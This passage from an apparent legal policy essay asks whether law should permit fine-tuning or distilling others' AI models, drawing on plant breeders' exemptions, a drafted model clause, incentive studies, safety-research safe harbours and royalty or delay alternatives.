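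However, the lettuce plants' Jaccard score of 0.97 indicates roughly how much they have in common, while a tiny p-value is only strong evidence that two models are related. A model fine-tuned for an afternoon and one retrained for months could both have p-values close to zero. Crossing the threshold should therefore create a presumption that the later developer started from the owner's model, but leave open whether the result is essentially derived. The developer could answer that both models came from a third, or use her training records to show how much she had added. Those records would serve the same purpose as a breeder's notes, and a statute that shifted the burden of proof would have to specify which ones developers must keep.

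When the weights are secret, the output test is too error-prone to shift the burden of proof on its own. A positive result could instead justify an order for an independent expert to compare the two models' weights in confidence and report only the result. A developer wrongly flagged by the test would then face an inspection rather than a full lawsuit.

Any such threshold would suit distillation poorly. A developer accused because of similar answers or a faint watermark would have to show where perhaps trillions of tokens came from, many of them from public web pages. A large lab might manage that, but a university group probably couldn't, and Euroseeds' warning about breeders who stop using competitors' varieties would apply especially to such a group. Until tests can distinguish deliberate distillation from the accidental use of public text, the owner of the original model should have to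 prove that the developer distilled it.

Someone would also have to maintain the tests. In the federation's studies, breeders supplied varieties under code numbers so that nobody could tell whose plants were whose, and the maize guidelines call for a review every five years. AI developers could similarly agree on a public set of control models, but they would have to update it far more often, because a set chosen in 2025 would already lack most of the models a developer might start from today.

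## Whether a statute should create such an exemption

The case for an exemption is easier to judge with specific wording to examine. The clause below follows the breeders' exemption as closely as the differences between seeds and models allow.

### A model clause

> (1) A person with lawful access to a model may, without the owner's consent, use it and its outputs to develop, test and study a different model, and make any copies needed to do so. (2) That person may use, sell or publish the new model without the owner's consent, unless it (a) is essentially derived from the owner's model or (b) needs the owner's model each time it runs. (3) A model is essentially derived from another if its weights come predominantly from the other and it keeps the other's essential characteristics. (4) A contract term is void so far as it forbids what this section permits. (5) Access is lawful unless the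 person gained it by theft, intrusion or fraud. (6) This section does not require anyone to give access to a model or create any right in one.

Subsection (1) mentions copying because a right to train on weights would be of little use to a developer who couldn't load them onto her own machines. The subsection does not cover a compressed copy of the owner's model, because that is not a "different" model. Subsection (3) treats the weights as the genotype, so a student model trained only on a teacher model's answers is never essentially derived from the teacher. Subsection (4) borrows from the Software Directive. Under subsection (5), a customer who opens an account honestly and then breaks a ban on training still has lawful access.

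Nobody has the equivalent of a breeder's right in a model, and subsection (6) keeps the clause from creating one by accident. If a new model is essentially derived from an old one, the old model's owner keeps any contract, copyright or trade secret claim she already had but gains no new one. A legislature that wanted owners to have a right to stop strangers as well as customers would have to create it separately.

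| Case | Developing the model | Using, selling or publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| A university fine-tunes an open-weight model for safety research | Free | Findings: free. New weights: depends on the original licence, because the model is essentially derived |
| A hospital trains an adapter for an open-weight model | Free | Depends on the original licence, because the adapter needs the original each time it runs |
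| A start-up sells a fine-tuned open-weight model | Free | Depends on the original licence, unless the start-up trained the model for so long that the original weights no longer predominate |
| A start-up sells a model distilled through a paid account | Free, whatever the provider's terms say | Free |
| A lab distils a model through false accounts | Not covered | Not covered |
| A developer merges two open-weight models | Free | Free if the models are unrelated and neither predominates; otherwise depends on the licence of the main or common source |

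The clause would change little for the university, the hospital or most fine-tuners, since permissive licences like DeepSeek's already allow what they do. It would matter most to the start-up with the paid account, which currently breaches its contract if it trains a competing model. Debate about the clause would therefore mostly concern distillation, where the plant breeders' exemption offers the least guidance.

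A start-up can freely sell an imitation of a closed model but may need consent to sell a fine-tuned version of a published one, because only the second sale includes the original's weights.

### The argument for the clause

The case for enacting it has four premises:

1. Progress in AI depends on building on existing models.
2. Owners' terms prevent useful work of this kind.
3. Owners would still recover their investment if the clause became law.
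4. Follow-on models do no special harm.

The clause is little needed if either of the first two is false, and it may do more harm than good if either of the others is.

### Whether progress depends on existing models

AI companies do learn from one another's models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against Sam Altman that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). His testimony is good evidence that distillation is common, but weaker evidence that progress depends on it.

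One objection is that open-weight models already give developers enough to build on. Cursor built Composer 2 on one without any exemption. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the US think tank IAPS, cites a British government estimate that the leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind the best American models in spring 2026. A hospital that wants help with radiology reports can probably manage with a model that far behind.

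Supporters of the clause can reply that this free supply depends on owners who may stop publishing or tighten their licences. IAPS also thinks distillation has probably helped the Chinese models stay so close. If so, part of the supply comes from a practice that closed labs forbid, and stricter enforcement would reduce that supply.

The objection still seems right about fine-tuning, because developers have plenty of models to start from. It is less convincing about distillation, because if only the newest closed models have a skill, a developer who wants to teach it to her own model cannot get good examples from an older one.

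### Whether owners' terms prevent useful work

The best evidence concerns safety research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that their terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws in their models. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures, and gave no explanation.

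Researchers responded by choosing less sensitive topics or holding back their findings. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, partly because they could test them on their own machines without the risk of having an account closed. Longpre et al. based these observations on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and acknowledge that this left out anyone the terms had deterred from the start.

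There is much less evidence that the terms prevent people from building products. Henderson and Lemley knew of no lawsuit to enforce them, and Musk's testimony suggests that large companies distil their rivals' models anyway. Supporters of an exemption can answer that the terms mainly restrain people who take contracts seriously, such as a hospital whose lawyers tell it to comply, and not a lab that uses thousands of false accounts. That is a fair criticism, but nobody seems to have measured how much product development the terms prevent.

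### Whether owners would recover their investment

A plant breeder can sell a variety for years before facing competition from its descendants, because a rival needs that long to breed a finished variety from it. If a wheat sells well for ten years and a rival needs eight to breed a better one from it, the owner faces no such competition for 80% of the wheat's commercial life. If a model earns most of its money within a year and a distilled rival appears after three months, the model's owner is free of such competition for 25% of that year.

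*The Economic Incentive to Innovate in Plants* (Moschini and Yerokhin, 2007) compares patents with breeders' rights in a simple model. It concludes that a research exemption, meaning the freedom to breed from protected varieties, inevitably weakens a private firm's incentive to innovate in the first place. The exemption may still be desirable when research is cheap relative to its likely returns, because it lets more firms work on improvements. When research is very costly or risky, breeders' rights may not give firms enough incentive.

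In *Patents, Research Exemption, and the Incentive for Sequential Innovation*, Moschini and Yerokhin (2008) then built a fuller model in which two firms repeatedly improve on the best existing product. They found that firms deciding whether to enter such a race always prefer full patents, but that whether society as a whole gains from an exemption depends on how the cost of the first innovation compares with the cost of improvements. In the working-paper version, they add that an exemption is most likely to give too little incentive when the initial research programme is expensive to set up.

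Frontier AI looks like the unfavourable case for an exemption, because the first firm spends enormous sums on chips and staff and distillation lets others follow cheaply. These stylised models of plant breeding can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be for AI, but they count against a full exemption for distilling the newest AI models.

The evidence from American farming also seems unfavourable at first. Until 1985, most US breeders of seed crops could get only a plant variety certificate, which left others free to breed from their varieties. Utility patents then became available, and these gave others no such freedom. *Flowers of Invention* (Moscona, 2026) compares crops such as wheat and beans, whose flowers make hybrids hard to produce, with crops such as maize and cucumbers. Breeders of crops like maize already had the natural protection of hybrids, so patents should have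 made less difference to them.

Over the next ten years, the number of new varieties rose by 119% in the first group relative to the second, and yields rose by 11%. Private research spending also increased. In an earlier draft, Moscona (2024) found that a listed company's share price rose when it received a plant patent but did not change measurably when it received a certificate.

The breeders' exemption was only one reason certificates were weak. Farmers could also save seed, and in 1982 they sowed more than 90% of US wheat land with seed from earlier harvests. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, courts interpreted the law as protecting only exact copies, which left owners exposed to "cosmetic breeding", the trivial changes that the rule on essentially derived varieties later addressed.

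*Les implications de la réglementation sur le marché des semences et l'innovation* (2015), a doctoral thesis, helps to separate these causes. It estimated the value of breeders' rights in France and found that farmers' freedom to save seed seems to have a larger effect than breeders' freedom to breed. If that holds elsewhere, much of what US breeders gained in 1985 came from stopping customers from copying their seed, not from stopping competitors from improving on it. The model clause does not let customers copy a model and use it in place of the original.

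Studies of the 1970 US Act disagree about its effect on wheat breeding. Alston and Venner (2000), in *The Effects of the U.S. Plant Variety Protection Act*, found that it had not increased private investment in wheat breeding or improved yields. Private varieties grew from 3% of US wheat acreage in 1970 to 30% in the 1990s, but Alston and Venner concluded that certificates had served mainly as a "marketing tool". They also describe public trials in Iowa in 1994 in which a single soybean genotype appeared as 30 different varieties. Kolady and Lesser (2009), in *Does Plant Variety Protection Contribute to Crop Productivity?*, found instead that protection had attracted private investment in wheat breeding and produced more high-yielding varieties.

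Canada is a closer test of the 1991 rules because it strengthened its breeders' rights in 2015 and kept the freedom to breed. Breeders there must also deposit protected varieties in a germbank, and others can breed from the deposits. *Impacts of changes to Canada's Plant Breeders' Rights Act* (Smyth, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021–22 survey in which 52% of respondents agreed that the changes had encouraged investment in breeding. A 2018 survey had found little effect, perhaps because breeding grants run for four to seven years and many breeders were still working on old ones.

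The survey suggests that stronger rights can encourage investment without ending free breeding, but the evidence is weak. Only 121 breeders and related businesses responded, and Smyth and colleagues concede that people who sell varieties may praise the rights whether or not the rights affect what they spend.

The plant studies therefore give owners less reason to fear an exemption than the 1985 figures suggest, but they all concern an industry in which improvement is slow. AI labs have kept investing heavily while, according to Musk, companies generally distilled one another's models. But a ban on distillation and efforts to detect it may have kept it less common than it would be if lawful. The third premise is plausible for fine-tuning but doubtful for rapid distillation of a lab's newest model.

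### Lost safeguards and national security

A bad wheat variety mostly harms the farmer who plants it, but a capable AI model without safeguards can help its users attack other people. Maldonado warns that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards, as fine-tuned ones can. A developer who relied on the model clause would have no duty to restore them.

Supporters of the clause can reply that an owner's consent is a poor substitute for safety regulation. An owner may license a dangerous version of her model to a customer who pays well, and refuse to license a harmless one that would compete with her. Governments do not always want the safeguards either. Maldonado notes that the US Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

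Article 18 of the 1991 UPOV Act makes the breeder's right independent of a country's rules on producing, certifying and trading seed, so a breeder who is free to sell under the exemption must still satisfy those rules. An AI exemption needs a similar subsection stating that it does not affect export controls or safety law. But that subsection would offer little protection in a country with very little safety law, where the model owner's terms may be the only legal restriction on a dangerous follow-on model.

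An article on the legal and security site Just Security makes the national security objection that capabilities extracted from American models could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems, and that the labs extracting them avoid the cost of developing them safely. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), an earlier memo from the think tank IAPS, cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests, which found that the armed forces were seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models.

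The clause would not protect a lab that used false accounts, but such a lab could still benefit from it indirectly. A start-up in Ohio could lawfully distil a frontier model through its own paid account and publish the student model's weights, which anyone in the world could then download. Today the start-up would be breaking its contract. A legislature worried about this could exclude the most capable teacher models from the exemption, or leave the publication of their student models to export law.

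It is unclear how much this route would add. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek used Claude far less than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet Sokhansanj points out that its models are among the most powerful in China. He wants a US government testing centre to test whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether it transfers or strips away safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would help an attacker just as much. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a crackdown on distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Even a delay could be valuable, so the fourth premise is unproven for frontier models.

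### The consistency argument

Supporters also defend the exemption on grounds of fairness. AI labs trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking, and defended this as fair use. Supporters say the labs should therefore tolerate others training on their models' output.

Two US government actions in September 2026 illustrate this argument. On 1 September, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* and other publishers. It called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative" and warned that a duty to license everything would make training impermissible. About a week later, US security agencies condemned Chinese labs for training on American models' outputs. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington "can't have it both ways". Sokhansanj makes a similar point about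 the labs, which have also benefited from open-source software and published research.

The comparison between distillation and the labs' own training on copyrighted text is uncomfortable for the labs, but it has weaknesses. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, whereas the labs complain mainly that customers who distilled their models broke a contract or lied to get an account. A novelist whose book ended up in a training set had usually made no agreement with the lab. This distinction is less persuasive where a lab collected text from websites whose terms forbade it.

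The labs can also argue that a distilled chatbot competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot is a poor substitute for a novel. The law on this kind of harm is unsettled. According to law professor Christopher Yoo's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026), the US Copyright Office and a judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* suggested that AI output that reduces sales of human work in general could count against fair use, even if no particular output resembles a protected book. The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rejected that theory. A lab that relies on *Bartz* when authors sue it will find it awkward to argue that student models trained on its model's answers reduce its sales.

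A legislature could treat authors and labs consistently by requiring permission or payment for both kinds of training, so consistency alone does not justify an exemption. The consistency argument also does not apply to a lab that licensed all its training data.

It does support a narrower rule based on reciprocity. A statute could stop a lab from enforcing a ban on training if the lab had itself trained on unlicensed work and claimed fair use. Plant breeders accept a similar reciprocity, since each can breed from the others' varieties. But a court would have to inspect the lab's training data, and the rule might apply to nearly every large lab, which would make it almost as broad as the model clause.

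### Safe harbours and a research exemption

Several narrower proposals would protect people who study models without allowing anyone to sell a competing model. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith, reported flaws promptly and kept the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would offer an independent review when it did.

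The second commitment would fill a gap in the model clause. The clause voids a ban on training, but a provider could still close the account of anyone who trained on its answers, because subsection (6) does not oblige anyone to give access. A legislature that wanted the exemption to work would need to restrict such retaliation.

The companies' response has been partial. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing that companies can adopt. But the news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and decides what work to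 offer them, and some are offered as little as five to ten hours a year.

This record favours legislation. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urges policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority. Maldonado wants Congress to write safe harbours for academic research, security testing and open-source development into the House bill on model extraction. These safe harbours would protect people from sanctions under the bill, but a lab could still sue for breach of contract unless Congress also overrode the lab's contract terms.

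A safe harbour for research and testing would do owners very little harm, because the researcher sells nothing, and it would cover work that owners' terms have been shown to obstruct. The case for it does not depend on the plant breeders' exemption. Safety is another reason for it, since researchers need permission to test whether a follow-on model has lost its safeguards.

A general research exemption would go further and let the university train new models, including ones distilled from closed models, as long as it did not sell them. Its drafters would have to avoid the American patent rule in *Madey*, which excludes professional research, and decide whether a company's laboratory qualifies. The hardest question would be whether publishing weights counts as research. If it does, a company can wait for a university to distil a closed model and then use the result, but if it doesn't, other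 scientists can't check the work properly. The Vicuna team were academics, but once they had released their changes to the base model, others could build on them. Maldonado's safe harbour for open-source development could raise the same problem on a larger scale.

### Payment or delay in place of a veto

A legislature could instead let developers sell follow-on models and require them to pay the original owner. Plant law in some places already does this for saved seed. *Plant Breeders’ Rights, Patents and Incentives to Innovate* (Hervouet and Langinier, 2015) describes a system in which farmers can replant part of their harvest but must compensate seed producers for the loss. The drafters of the 1991 Act also considered payment for essentially derived varieties.

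A statutory royalty would suit fine-tuned models fairly well, because the original owner's share of the computation is a rough basis for setting the amount. Suppose the royalty were 8% of revenue for a model whose computation was all someone else's. If training Kimi accounted for a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2, Cursor would owe Moonshot 2% of its revenue from Composer 2. Moonshot could not block the sale, and Cursor would not have to negotiate before it knew whether the product would succeed. Someone would still have to choose the rate, and one that was too low would discourage labs from publishing their weights.

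A royalty is harder to set for distillation. A developer with a paid account has already paid for every answer, but usually far less than the teacher model cost to train. At $15 per million tokens, the 6.8 billion tokens in the earlier estimate of Moonshot's use of Claude would cost $102,000, or about 0.16% of the reported $63 million cost of training GPT-4. Providers could charge more for answers that customers intend to train on, but they would have to find out which customers were training on them. The tests for distillation are not yet good enough to enforce a royalty that developers have a strong incentive to avoid.

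A delayed exemption, modelled on the ten-year limit that Denmark proposed in 1991, might work better. Labs could enforce their ban on training competing models for, say, a year after each teacher model's release, after which the ban would be void for that model. Labs would regain some of the lead that a wheat breeder has naturally, and start-ups could learn from slightly older models without fear of a lawsuit. Because labs often retire models within a year or two, they would have to keep them available for the right to be worth much. With that condition, a delay seems easier to defend than immediate freedom to sell distilled models, because it directly addresses the speed that makes distillation different from breeding.
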